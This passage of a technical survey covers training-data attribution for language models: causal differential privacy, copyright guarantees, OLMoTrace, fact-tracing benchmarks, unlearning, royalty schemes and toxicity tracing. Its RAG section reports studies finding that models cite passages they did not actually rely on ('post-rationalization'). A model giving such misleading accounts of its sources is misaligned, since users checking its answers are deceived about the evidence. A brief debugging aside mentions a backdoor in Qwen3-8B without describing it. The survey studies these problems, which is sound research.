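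These numbers come from a theoretical model in which an algorithm can't label a rare kind of example without having seen one. In practice, trained models can often infer something from related cases. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes how far the theory extends to typical data sets as unclear. Feldman and Zhang's experiments on memorized images support the theory for image classifiers, but VaultGemma's results don't test it, because its benchmarks don't separate rare facts from common ones.

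### Differential privacy as a causal property

Researchers have disagreed about whether differential privacy assumes that data points are independent. In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue that the disagreement comes from confusing causation with association. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both take part in a private survey about a genetic disease. Byron's answer also carries information about Ada's genes, so the published result can reveal more about her than her own answer would. Guaranteeing a limit on what the result reveals about her would require a further assumption, such as independent data points.

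A limit on what her answer *causes* needs no such assumption. Let $O$ be the output and $D_i$ the data point that person $i$ submits, and let $\mathrm{do}(D_i=d)$ mean that we set this data point to $d$ and leave the others alone. Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy with $\delta=0$ is equivalent to requiring, for all values $d$ and $d'$ and every output $o$,

$$\Pr[O=o\mid \mathrm{do}(D_i=d)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[O=o\mid \mathrm{do}(D_i=d')].$$

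The inequality has to hold for every possible population. Otherwise, an algorithm could satisfy the definition even if it violated the inequality for combinations of data that never occur in the population at hand. The inequality makes $e^\varepsilon$ a limit on *relative risk*, the ratio medical researchers use to compare the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment.

Changing Ada's genes can have up to twice the effect of changing her answer, measured in $\varepsilon$, because her genes also affect Byron's answer. The same distinction applies to training data. Differential privacy limits the effect of removing one news report of an event while all the others stay in place. If the event had never happened, none of the reports would exist, and the limit for a single report would not apply. Leave-one-out attribution also concerns the removal of one report, so a low score doesn't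 mean that the model would have been the same if the event hadn't happened.

### Similar guarantees for copyright

The law in the United States and many other countries treats a work as an infringing copy only if its maker had access to the original and the two are substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn the question of access into a comparison with a "safe" model trained without the work. A model $p$ is *$k$-near access-free* if, for every copyrighted work $C$, every prompt $x$ and every output $y$,

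$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^k\,\mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x).$$

If the safe model has a chance of $2^{-100}$ of producing something substantially similar to $C$ and $k=10$, the actual model has a chance of at most $2^{-90}$. Unlike differential privacy, this definition limits a model's outputs rather than the contents of its parameters. A model could store its entire training set and still meet the definition, provided it never reproduced the works.

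The simplest safe model comes from leave-one-out retraining, but this requires a separate model for every work. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data in two, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each half. The final model gives each output the smaller of the two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1. Suppose that each model has memorized one work and produces it half the time:

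| Output | First model | Second model | Smaller of the two | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The final model never produces either work, and $k$ is 1. If copies of work A had been in both halves, both models could have memorized it, and the final model would then reproduce it. The final model would still satisfy the definition, because the supposedly safe model would copy the work too. The construction also changes the counterfactual, since each safe model lacks half the data, not just the work in question.

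The limit can fail even without duplicates. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that this construction can reproduce a work verbatim when a prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. For example, suppose a prompt makes the first model produce work A every time, while the second spreads its probability evenly over a million outputs, one of which is A. Only A has a nonzero probability under both models, so after rescaling, the final model always produces it. The value of $k$ for this prompt is about 20, which is so large that the guarantee doesn't rule out copying.

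Cohen also shows that a user can recover $k$ bits of the training data with each prompt, so a low $k$ doesn't prevent copying over many prompts. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its guarantee applies to the model itself, so more prompts can't weaken it.

Cohen also summarizes other critics' legal and practical objections. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that someone who copied a work can't defend themselves by showing they would otherwise have copied it from elsewhere. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright can't be reduced to privacy. Cohen agrees, but thinks Vyas and colleagues never claimed it could. Several critics doubt that developers can remove duplicates thoroughly enough, and Cohen accepts that this is a problem for differential privacy too.

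Cohen's alternative, *clean-room copyright protection*, compares a user's chance of copying a work with the chance if training had excluded the work and everything derived from it. If the chance without this material is at most $\beta$, the chance with it must be at most $\kappa$. The guarantee covers users who don't set out to copy, but not those who paste a protected text into the prompt and ask for it back. Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this protection if the data set contains no more than one item derived from each copyrighted work. The original inequality illustrates this for a single work. If $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, a one-in-a-million chance of copying without the work is at most 2.7 in a million with it. Applying Cohen's result to a real collection means finding every quotation, translation and adaptation of each work.

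### Attribution in a private model

Cohen also describes a definition by Livni and colleagues of when an algorithm has to credit its inputs, under which a differentially private algorithm never has to. Exempting it may be reasonable for one input at a time, but not for a collection. With $\varepsilon=1$, each of three documents alone can raise the probability of an answer by a factor of at most 2.7, but all three together can raise it from 1 to 20 percent.

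Small single-example effects are also hard to measure. Suppose we retrain a private model many times, with and without one document, and check whether each model answers a question correctly. If the document raises the chance of a correct answer from 1 to 2.7 percent, the most that $\varepsilon=1$ allows, we need about 500 models of each kind before the difference is twice its standard error. A ranking of individual documents based on fewer runs could be mostly noise.

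A per-sequence guarantee sets no useful limit on the combined effect of a publisher's text when that text fills thousands of sequences. The text could have a large effect on a differentially private model or almost none, and finding out requires the same leave-group-out comparison as for any other model.

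## Documents that produced an answer and documents that support it

The methods described so far look for training data that changed a model. Someone checking one of the model's answers needs a document that states the answer, and the model may never have trained on that document. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, point out that researchers had been calling both searches "attribution". They use *contributive attribution* for identifying the training sources that caused an output, and *corroborative attribution* for identifying sources that support it.

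### Definitions of support and contribution

In their running example, a model answers the question "What is the diameter of the moon?" with "3,475 kilometers". They write the part of the answer that needs a source as $z=(x,y,i,j)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and $i$ and $j$ mark where the part begins and ends. Each claim in a long answer can then have its own sources. For a source $s$, support is a yes-or-no matter:

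$$v_{\text{corr}}(z,s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } s \text{ corroborates } z\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

"Corroborates" can mean that the source contains the statement's exact words, makes the same statement in other words, or logically implies it. If an answer gives a diameter as 3,475 kilometers, a page that gives it as 3,475,000 meters fails the exact-words test but passes the other two.

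Contribution compares the model with one trained without $s$. The usual version measures how much the loss on the answer changes. Worledge and colleagues add a version based on meaning. If $y'$ is the answer that the model gives when trained without $s$, then

$$v_{\text{CCO}}(z,s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } v_{\text{corr}}(z,y')=0\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The source contributed if the retrained model's answer no longer supports the original one, as with "At least 3,000 kilometers". If the model instead answers "3,475,000 meters", the source did not contribute, although the loss on the original wording may have risen a great deal. As of 2023, Worledge and colleagues knew of no attribution method for language models that worked this way.

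The same documents support an answer whichever model gives it, and they can come from anywhere. Documents that contributed to the answer have to be in the model's training data, and they can differ between two models that give the same answer. A document can also support a false answer, so its value as evidence depends on how reliable its source is. If a page gives the wrong diameter and a model learns it from that page and repeats it, the page both caused the answer and supports it.

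The two properties can occur in any combination:

| Document | Contributed to "3,475 kilometers"? | Supports it? |
|---|---|---|
| The only training page that gives the moon's diameter | Yes | Yes |
| A table of planets' diameters, without which the model would give the moon's radius | Yes | No |
| An encyclopedia entry on the moon, published after training | No | Yes |
| A bread recipe whose removal leaves the answer unchanged | No | No |

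Many training pages that state a well-known fact also belong in the third row. If a thousand pages give the moon's diameter, removing one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

### Finding exact matches with OLMoTrace

In *OLMoTrace* (2025), Liu, Blanton and colleagues describe a tool that finds passages in a model's response that also occur word for word in its training data. It works with OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. For the largest of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It works in five steps:

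1. From each position in the response, find the longest run of tokens that occurs somewhere in the training data. Keep runs of whole words that stay within one sentence and one line, and discard any run that lies inside a longer one.
2. Multiply together the frequencies of the tokens in each run, and keep the runs with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each remaining run, choosing at random if there are more.
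4. Merge overlapping runs into one highlighted passage, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by their similarity to the question and response, using *BM25*, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight.

The second step favors unusual wording over length. If five words each make up 1 percent of the training text, their frequencies multiply to $10^{-10}$. If three words each make up 0.001 percent, their frequencies multiply to $10^{-15}$, so the tool selects the three rare words over the five common ones.

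The first step is fast because Liu and colleagues prepare an index in advance. It lists every position in the training data, sorted like a dictionary by the text that follows each position. To find the longest match for a phrase, the tool looks up where the phrase would fall in this list. The entry that shares the most opening words with the phrase is directly before or after that point. Tracing an average response of 458 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

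A match shows that the training data contain the matched words. It doesn't show that the model learned them from the matching document, because the model might have written the same words without it. Exact matching is also one of Worledge and colleagues' tests for whether a document supports an answer, but it compares only wording. If an answer gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers", those words could match a page about the length of a road, or one that says this figure for the moon is a myth. A page that gives the diameter in meters supports the answer but may not match it.

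Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as evidence for it. They chose exact matches because they assumed such documents were likely to be influential, but they didn't test this by removing any from the training data. They did test relevance by having a second language model judge the documents for 98 conversations. It rated 63 percent of the top-ranked documents and 55 percent of the top five as relevant. The tool is therefore better suited to finding candidates for a person to read. In one example, a response states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the user can open a matching page to check its context and source.

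Later work describes further limits of exact matching. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that merging overlapping runs can produce a highlighted passage that never occurs whole in the training data. In code, renaming the variables breaks a long match into short pieces that many documents share, and *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the true source then no longer ranks first. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgments by an OLMo model and found that 86 percent of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1 percent in its decision. The small share is unsurprising because decisions are presumably short, but it leaves few matching tokens to trace in the part of the response that matters most.

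### Tracing facts to the data

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues created FTRACE-TREx, a benchmark that tests whether contributive methods can find corroborating documents. It pairs facts with the training sentences that state them, and a method does well if it ranks those sentences highly. The test assumes that the sentences stating a fact are the ones the model learned it from.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured support and influence separately. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text and tested it with 5,415 facts, using prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country". They then compared BM25, which doesn't use the model at all, with several other methods, including TrackStar, a gradient method of their own. TrackStar scores a document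 by

$$\bar G(z_{\text{doc}})\cdot\bar G(z_{\text{query}}),$$

where each $\bar G$ is a gradient that they correct for curvature, compress and rescale to length 1. The rescaling stops documents with large gradients from topping every list. It also discards information about size, so the score estimates a document's effect relative to the strength of its gradient.

"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" measured support by checking whether the top-ranked documents stated the fact being traced. To measure influence, it trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved document and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, then averaged this change over the ten top-ranked documents. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, was better at finding documents that stated the fact. The documents found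 by TrackStar, the paper's gradient-based method, raised the probability more.

Many of the documents that TrackStar ranked highly stated the fact. Others only strengthened the model's priors about a type of question, a common answer, or a name, as the table of planets did in the moon example. The two rankings were more similar for larger models and for models trained on more text.

The influence test measures only the effect of training the finished model further on a page, so, as with the PBRF, a page may score near zero if the model already fits its content well. TrackStar uses gradients from the finished model, so this test suits it better than removing documents from pretraining would. The queries used the correct answer whether or not the model gave it, so some scores are for answers the model never produced.

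TRAK ranked supporting sentences much lower when there were more candidates to search. In earlier tests, which hid the supporting sentences among about 300 others, it had a *mean reciprocal rank* of 0.401. This is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first supporting sentence, so a score of 1 means that a supporting sentence always came first. When Chang and colleagues searched all 19.6 million sentences, the score fell to 0.001.

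### Removing every document that states a fact

FTRACE-TREx is small enough to test attribution methods directly by removing documents and retraining. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on the benchmark's 1.56 million training examples. They chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward. The data contained 11,522 examples that state these facts, so they removed that many examples according to each method's ranking and fine-tuned the original model again. When they removed nothing, the retrained models answered 86 percent of the 50 questions correctly.

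In the table, "log-odds" means that the score uses the gradient of each training example's log-odds instead of its loss.

| Examples removed | Share of supporting examples removed | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same types |
|---|---|---|---|
| All supporting examples | 100% | 9 points | 1 point |
| Highest-ranked by BM25 | 76% | 15 points | 2 points |
| Highest-ranked by TRAK | 13% | 8 points | 4 points |
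| Highest-ranked by TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 points | 12 points |
| Highest-ranked by EK-FAC | 17% | 30 points | 11 points |
| Highest-ranked by EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 points | 15 points |

Removing every example labeled as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 9 points, while removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered it by up to 44, even though most of the supporting examples remained. This is the strongest evidence that the documents that support an answer can differ from those that contribute to producing it. Yu and colleagues found that the most damaging removals included examples that teach the pattern of answers to a type of question, which explains why accuracy also fell on other facts of the same types.

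A model can still answer questions after losing every document that answers them, perhaps because its pretraining data included many of the facts. In that case, fine-tuning would mostly have taught it to produce them in the required form. The benchmark's labels are generated automatically, so some unlabeled sentences may also imply the facts. Either explanation would limit the result to models that build on earlier training. A model trained from the start without any statement of a fact might do much worse.

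The table also shows that using gradients doesn't by itself make a method good at finding causes. Removing the examples picked by the usual version of TRAK did no more damage than removing the supporting examples, and apparently less than removing those picked by BM25.

### A benchmark of invented facts

BM25 beat influence functions in some fact-tracing studies and lost to them in others. Yu and colleagues note that these studies differed in too many ways for anyone to tell why. They introduce the *Controlled Attribution Benchmark*, which changes one property of the training data at a time. Its facts are invented, so a model can't have learned them anywhere else, and the documents that state a fact should also be the ones the model learned it from.

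In the main task, the researchers added new words to the vocabulary of Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with about 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on documents about 50 invented functions. Each function returns a single invented value regardless of its input. Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, such as tutorials and test suites, and none of the documents used the wording of the test question, "The output of f(67) is". Each function had between 1 and 50 documents, which covered the same fact in different words.

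If $N$ documents state the fact, *recall* is the share of them that a method places among its top $N$. Random ranking gives 0.02.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK, gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| TRAK, compressed to 126,976 numbers | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
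| Gradient similarity | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50. Much of this drop comes from compression, since the version that keeps more of each gradient still finds half of the documents.

As the number of documents per fact rises across the table, the number of times the model saw each one falls, from 200 with one document to 4 with 50, because Yu and colleagues kept training at about 1,000 steps. Low scores could also be partly correct. With 50 documents on the same fact, removing any one should hardly matter, so even perfect leave-one-out scores might not put all 50 at the top. This counts as a failure on the benchmark, where the correct answer is every supporting document.

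### Why the evidence gets lost within a document

Yu and colleagues trace the low recall to methods scoring whole documents. A document's score is an average over its tokens, but only a few tokens carry the fact, such as the value the function returns. By the end of training, the model predicts those tokens with confidence, so their loss gradients are almost zero, and the other tokens add noise to the score.

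They switched to the gradient of each token's log-odds, which doesn't shrink in this way, and averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with gradient similarity, recall was 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with only the top ten tokens, 0.35 with only log-odds, and 1.00 with both.

That test included *distractors*, short texts that imitate the test question but concern a different function. A second task taught the model rules for sorting objects into two queues, such as sending luggage with a red strap to one queue and other luggage to the other. The table gives average recall before and after both changes:

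| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.07 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.99 | 0.04 → 0.31 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 → 1.00 | 0.06 → 1.00 | 0.19 → 0.55 |
| TrackStar | 0.14 → 0.96 | 0.03 → 0.13 | 0.07 → 0.32 |
| TRAK, compressed layer by layer | 0.62 → 0.87 | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.07 → 0.06 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The standard version of TRAK, whose recall collapsed in the earlier table, isn't among the methods that recovered. It compresses the whole gradient at once, so it has no scores for separate tokens. It already uses log-odds, but then multiplies by a factor that brings the shrinking back. Without this factor, its recall with 50 documents per fact was still 0.07.

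Distractors rank too high partly because they are short. They have about 12 tokens, while the real documents have about 240. If a real document's token scores add up to 24 and a distractor's add up to 2.4, their averages are 0.1 and 0.2, so averaging ranks the distractor higher. With log-odds gradients, adding up the token scores instead of averaging them raised the recall of gradient similarity from 0.05 to 0.85, without selecting any tokens.

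The log-odds change also alters the question, because training follows the gradient of the loss. A score based on a document's log-odds therefore no longer estimates what one more step on that document would do. It may still be a better guide to what happened earlier in training, when the model did not yet predict the fact confidently and the fact's tokens had large gradients. The removal experiment on FTRACE-TREx supports this view. For every gradient method that Yu and colleagues tested there, removing documents according to the log-odds rankings did more damage.

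Documents other than the ground-truth ones also influence correct answers, so Yu and colleagues go too far in stating that these answers are "influenced exclusively by our ground-truth documents". Documents about the other functions teach the model that such functions return a constant, which helps it answer for inputs it hasn't seen. The distractors affect the model too, since average accuracy was lower with them at every number of documents per fact. Some documents counted as errors in this benchmark may therefore be causes of the answer that don't support it.

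Another limit of the benchmark is that a function's name appears in the question and in every document about it, so BM25, a plain word search, finds nearly all of them. The benchmark can expose faults in gradient methods, but it can't show that anyone needs those methods to find supporting documents.

### Citations in retrieved answers

Many systems use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which they search for passages relevant to a user's question, put them in the prompt, and have the model cite them in its answer. A citation for "3,475 kilometers" is correct if the passage gives that diameter. But the model may have learned the figure in training, written it from memory, and then cited a passage that matched. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this *post-rationalization* in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation *faithful* only if the model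 relied on the cited document, and report that up to 57 percent of citations were not faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. The model answered each question from five passages and ended every sentence with one citation. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in the answer, added them to a passage the answer hadn't cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

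On three sets of questions about Wikipedia content, the citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of sentences. On a fourth set, based on web pages, it moved for 3 percent. The added words account for the whole effect, because without them the prompt and answer are the same as the originals.

The control also matters in a different version of the test, in which Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the original answer already cited for another sentence. The new answers cited that passage in 79 to 90 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for the original answers. Without that comparison, the result would look like a much larger effect.

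They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations moved about as often as the original model's. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one.

Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that four copied words can redirect about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions. They draw the stronger conclusion that this share of citations is unfaithful. But the model may have relied on the Heath Ledger article in the first run and on the added words in the second, in which case both citations would be faithful. An unchanged citation may also be unfaithful, because the model may have already known the answer and preferred the better-matching passage.

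### Removing passages from the prompt

A more direct way to test reliance is to remove the passage. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) do this in *ContextCite*. They keep the model's original response fixed, remove random subsets of the passages or sentences in the prompt, and measure how probable the response remains. They then fit

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid S)}{1-p(y\mid S)}\approx w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i ,$$

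where $S$ is the set of passages left in the prompt, $p(y\mid S)$ is the probability of the original response, and $w_i$ is the score of passage $i$. This has the same form as a linear datamodel, with passages in place of training examples. The model's parameters never change, so each measurement takes one run of the model instead of a new training run.

Suppose that passage 1 gives the moon's diameter and passage 2 is about lunar calendars. One model never learned the diameter in training, and another did. The table gives the probability of "3,475 kilometers" for each:

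| Passages in the prompt | Model that hadn't learned it | Model that had learned it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both models might cite passage 1, and both citations would be correct. Passage 1 has a score of 4.4 for the first model, because it raises the log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2, and a score of 0 for the second. The second model's answer came from its training data, which ContextCite doesn't examine, so finding the documents that produced it would require one of the training-data methods.

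Repeated passages cause the same difficulty as repeated training documents. If both passages gave the diameter, fitting the formula to all four combinations would give each a score of 2.2, although removing either one alone would leave the first model's answer unchanged.

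## Which question each use needs

People use attribution scores to make decisions, such as which examples to delete or how to divide a payment, and different decisions require different counterfactuals. An engineer with a faulty classifier can work with a rough ranking of suspect examples, because she will look at them before changing anything. A company that has promised to delete someone's data needs more than a ranking, because its promise is about the model it would have had without that data.

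### Debugging

When a language model gives wrong answers to one kind of question, an engineer may have to decide which training examples to inspect, correct or remove. The behavior measure should isolate the fault, as the answer logit did for the backdoor in Qwen3-8B.

A local response is often good enough for finding faulty training examples. An influence function may rank them near the top even if it gets the size of every effect wrong, and an engineer can rule out each false alarm just by reading it. The main exception is a false statement that the model has memorized, which gets almost no local score. The engineer can trace it by searching the data for the statement or by using a method that follows the training run. Leave-one-out scores can also be misleading, because they can all be zero when several examples teach the same error.

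To find out whether a fix worked, a developer has to retrain the model and check that the fault is gone and the wanted behavior remains. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which a whole data set is removed. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many sources, each with its own purpose, and a model that learns to reject false statements may start rejecting true ones too. Leaving out CoCoNot, one of the data sets, made models reject true statements less often, while they still rejected more than 90 percent of false ones. The comparison doesn't show which examples in CoCoNot were responsible, but a developer who can do without the whole data set doesn't need to know.

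Some developers would like to find such faults before training. In *predictive data debugging*, the interpretability company Goodfire claims that its new approach can predict what a model will learn from preference data and identify the clusters of examples responsible. To test such a prediction, a developer would have to train the model with and without those clusters.

### Unlearning

A developer may have to remove data from a finished model because of the European Union's "right to be forgotten", or because the data turned out to be poisoned or out of date. Call these data the *forget set* $F$ and the rest the *retain set*. Retraining on the retain set alone certainly removes the effect of $F$, so researchers use it as the standard for unlearning. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give the exact version as

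$$\mathcal U(\mathcal A(\mathcal D),F)\overset{d}{=}\mathcal A(\mathcal D\setminus F).$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the training procedure, $\mathcal U$ is the unlearning procedure, which starts from the trained model, and $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. An approximate version allows a small difference. For every set $E$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[\mathcal U(\mathcal A(\mathcal D),F)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\mathcal A(\mathcal D\setminus F)\in E]+\delta,$$

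and the same must hold with the two procedures swapped. The inequality has the same form as differential privacy, but differential privacy limits the effect of data during training, while unlearning removes it afterward. There is no single behavior measure, because the definition covers every behavior of the model at once.

The definition of unlearning also determines what a deletion achieves. If someone asks a developer to delete one of three documents that state a fact about them, a model retrained without that document would still learn the fact from the other two, so perfect unlearning leaves the fact in the model. To remove it, the developer has to include all three documents in the forget set.

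The simplest method, further training on the retain set, can fail completely. The examples in the two-parameter model have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1). Further training without the second example leaves the parameters at (1, 2), while retraining from zero without it ends at (1, 0).

Many unlearning methods therefore also raise the loss on the forget set, but the developer doesn't know when to stop. The retrained model would predict 1 for the second example instead of 3, a loss of 4, and the developer can't know this number without retraining. Georgiev and colleagues call this the *missing targets* problem. When they tested SCRUB, an existing method, different images reached the right values at different times, and many then went past them.

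If the developer had the retrained model's outputs but not its parameters, she could fine-tune the original model to reproduce those outputs on the forget set and on a sample of the retain set. Georgiev and colleagues call this *oracle matching*. In the two-parameter model, the retrained model outputs 1 for both inputs, and only its parameters, (1, 0), produce those outputs.

To avoid the retraining, they predict the outputs with data attribution. If $f(x)$ is the model's present output for input $x$, and $\beta_i(x)$ is the coefficient of example $i$ in a linear datamodel for $x$, the target is

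$$h(x)=f(x)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x).$$

The combined method, called *Datamodel Matching*, works only if the scores predict the results of retraining. An influence function gives the second example in the two-parameter model a score of 0, so the targets would equal the model's current outputs and the "unlearned" model would be identical to the original.

Georgiev and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. For each image, they compared the margins of 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones. Oracle matching came close to full retraining with less than 5 percent of its compute, while shorter retraining needed more than 60 percent to do as well on the forget set. Predicted outputs worked nearly as well as true ones. Earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

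These compute figures exclude fitting the datamodels, which Georgiev and colleagues treat as a one-time step. They tested the compute needed for fitting separately, using between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained models. If fitting takes 10,000 full training runs and each deletion then takes 5 percent of one, the method saves compute only after about 10,500 requests. Training on subsets takes less compute and would lower that number, but handling many requests with a single retraining would raise it. TRAK scores took 1,000 times less compute and gave worse results, though still better than those of earlier methods.

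When the forget set was a random selection of images, it was enough to predict the model's output on each image from that image's effect on itself, but this worked less well when the selection was not random. Real deletion requests usually cover related data, such as all of one person's photographs, so the scores have to include the images' effects on one another.

Unlearning can also converge slowly. Georgiev and colleagues studied a linear regression with 400 parameters, 100 examples and a penalty that gives it a single solution. To forget five examples, the parameters had to move almost entirely in directions that the other 95 don't affect. Fine-tuning on the forget set moves the parameters in these directions directly, while further training on the retain set does so only through the penalty. The researchers prove that with random batches, the squared error of oracle matching shrinks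 exponentially with the number of steps $t$, while that of ordinary further training shrinks no faster than $1/t^2$.

Matching outputs on a sample of images is still a weaker condition than the definition requires. Some outputs on the retain set drifted from those of retrained models, and the tests covered only single requests and tasks with few classes. But retraining is the right standard, even if the method falls short of it. A developer who instead trains a model to refuse questions about the deleted data may leave the information in its parameters, where someone could recover it.

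### Compensation

Suppose a developer has \$100 to divide among three owners of training data. Owners A and B each supply 1,000 articles, and both sets contain the same information. Owner C supplies 500 articles with different information that is equally valuable to the model. The table compares three ways to divide the money. One of them, *licensed use*, pays a fixed rate per article.

| Basis of payment | A | B | C |
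|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | \$0 | \$0 | \$100 |
| Shapley share | \$25 | \$25 | \$50 |
| Licensed use | \$40 | \$40 | \$20 |

Leave-one-out pays A and B nothing, although the model would lose half its value without both of them. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, reject it for this reason and propose a royalty based on Shapley values. When a customer pays for a generated text or image $x$, they measure how much a group of owners $S$ contributed to it by

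$$v(S)=\log\frac{p_S(x\mid Q)}{p_\emptyset(x\mid Q)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the prompt, $p_S$ is the probability from a model trained with the data of the owners in $S$, and $p_\emptyset$ is the probability from a model trained only on material that needs no payment. If $\phi_i$ is owner $i$'s Shapley value, the owner's share of the royalty is

$$\frac{\max(\phi_i,0)}{\sum_j\max(\phi_j,0)}.$$

The developer keeps part of the revenue for its own work. Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest setting that share by treating the developer as another player, without whom no group of owners earns anything. With a single owner, each side gets half. If $k$ owners hold interchangeable data, the developer gets $k/(k+1)$, because it earns the credit in every order of arrival except those where it comes first. With nine such owners, the developer would keep 90 percent and each owner would get about 1 percent.

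The scheme was tested on paintings by four artists, logos of four brands and five collections of text, with a model fine-tuned on different combinations of the sources. For images in the style of one artist, that artist usually received the largest share. For an abstract of a medical paper, collections of medical text had the highest values, and proceedings of the European Parliament, much of which isn't in English, had a negative value. These results are plausible, but they don't show that the shares are accurate enough to base payments on.

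The formula has a flaw in that it always divides the whole royalty, however small the owners' total contribution. Two owners who each raise the log-probability by 0.01 get half each, just as they would if each had raised it by 10. When the model generated logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, which appeared in none of the four brands' data, the four brands received nearly equal shares. Wang, Deng and colleagues consider this appropriate, since none of the four had a direct connection to the output, but together they still received the whole royalty. A scheme could avoid this by paying less when the total contribution is small.

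The scheme also assumes honest owners. Wang, Deng and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could gain by submitting copies, as is true whenever Shapley values divide credit among separate submissions. The scheme also needs much more compute as owners are added, because four owners have only 16 possible combinations and 20 have over a million. The researchers mention In-Run Data Shapley as a way to save compute, but it values data within one training run and may give the first of three copies all the credit.

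There is a good economic argument for paying data owners by causal share. Owners earn more for data that improve what customers buy, so they have a reason to supply material that models lack. Authors can also earn money when their work helped produce an output that doesn't resemble it.

The main argument against paying owners shares based on attribution is that a developer copies a work whether or not it affects the output. An owner whose articles have close substitutes gets little, and one whose articles make the output less likely gets nothing. The share also depends on the training procedure and the sample of outputs, which an owner may have no way to check. A license requires only a price and a record of what the developer used, although the developer can end up paying a great deal for material that adds nothing.

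Norway's 2026 agreement between Kopinor and the country's media businesses is a license of this sort. A group comparison like Mímir's can support paying newspapers as a group, but it doesn't determine what each one should get.

Shapley shares are easiest to defend when there are a few large, distinct sources, which is also where Wang, Deng and colleagues expect their scheme to work best. With thousands of small owners, most shares would be smaller than the random variation between training runs, so payment for use is easier to justify.

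### Tracing an unwanted behavior

In safety work, a developer may have to decide which training data to change so that the next model no longer behaves dangerously. Reading the highest-ranked documents isn't enough, because they may look responsible for the behavior without causing it. A developer who removes them and assumes the problem is solved may deploy a model that still behaves dangerously.

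In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) ran this check for toxic language. They trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, on a billion tokens of web text and used influence functions to find the documents that most encouraged toxic completions. Removing up to 10 percent of the data and retraining from scratch reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably less fluent, perhaps partly because it had less text to learn from.

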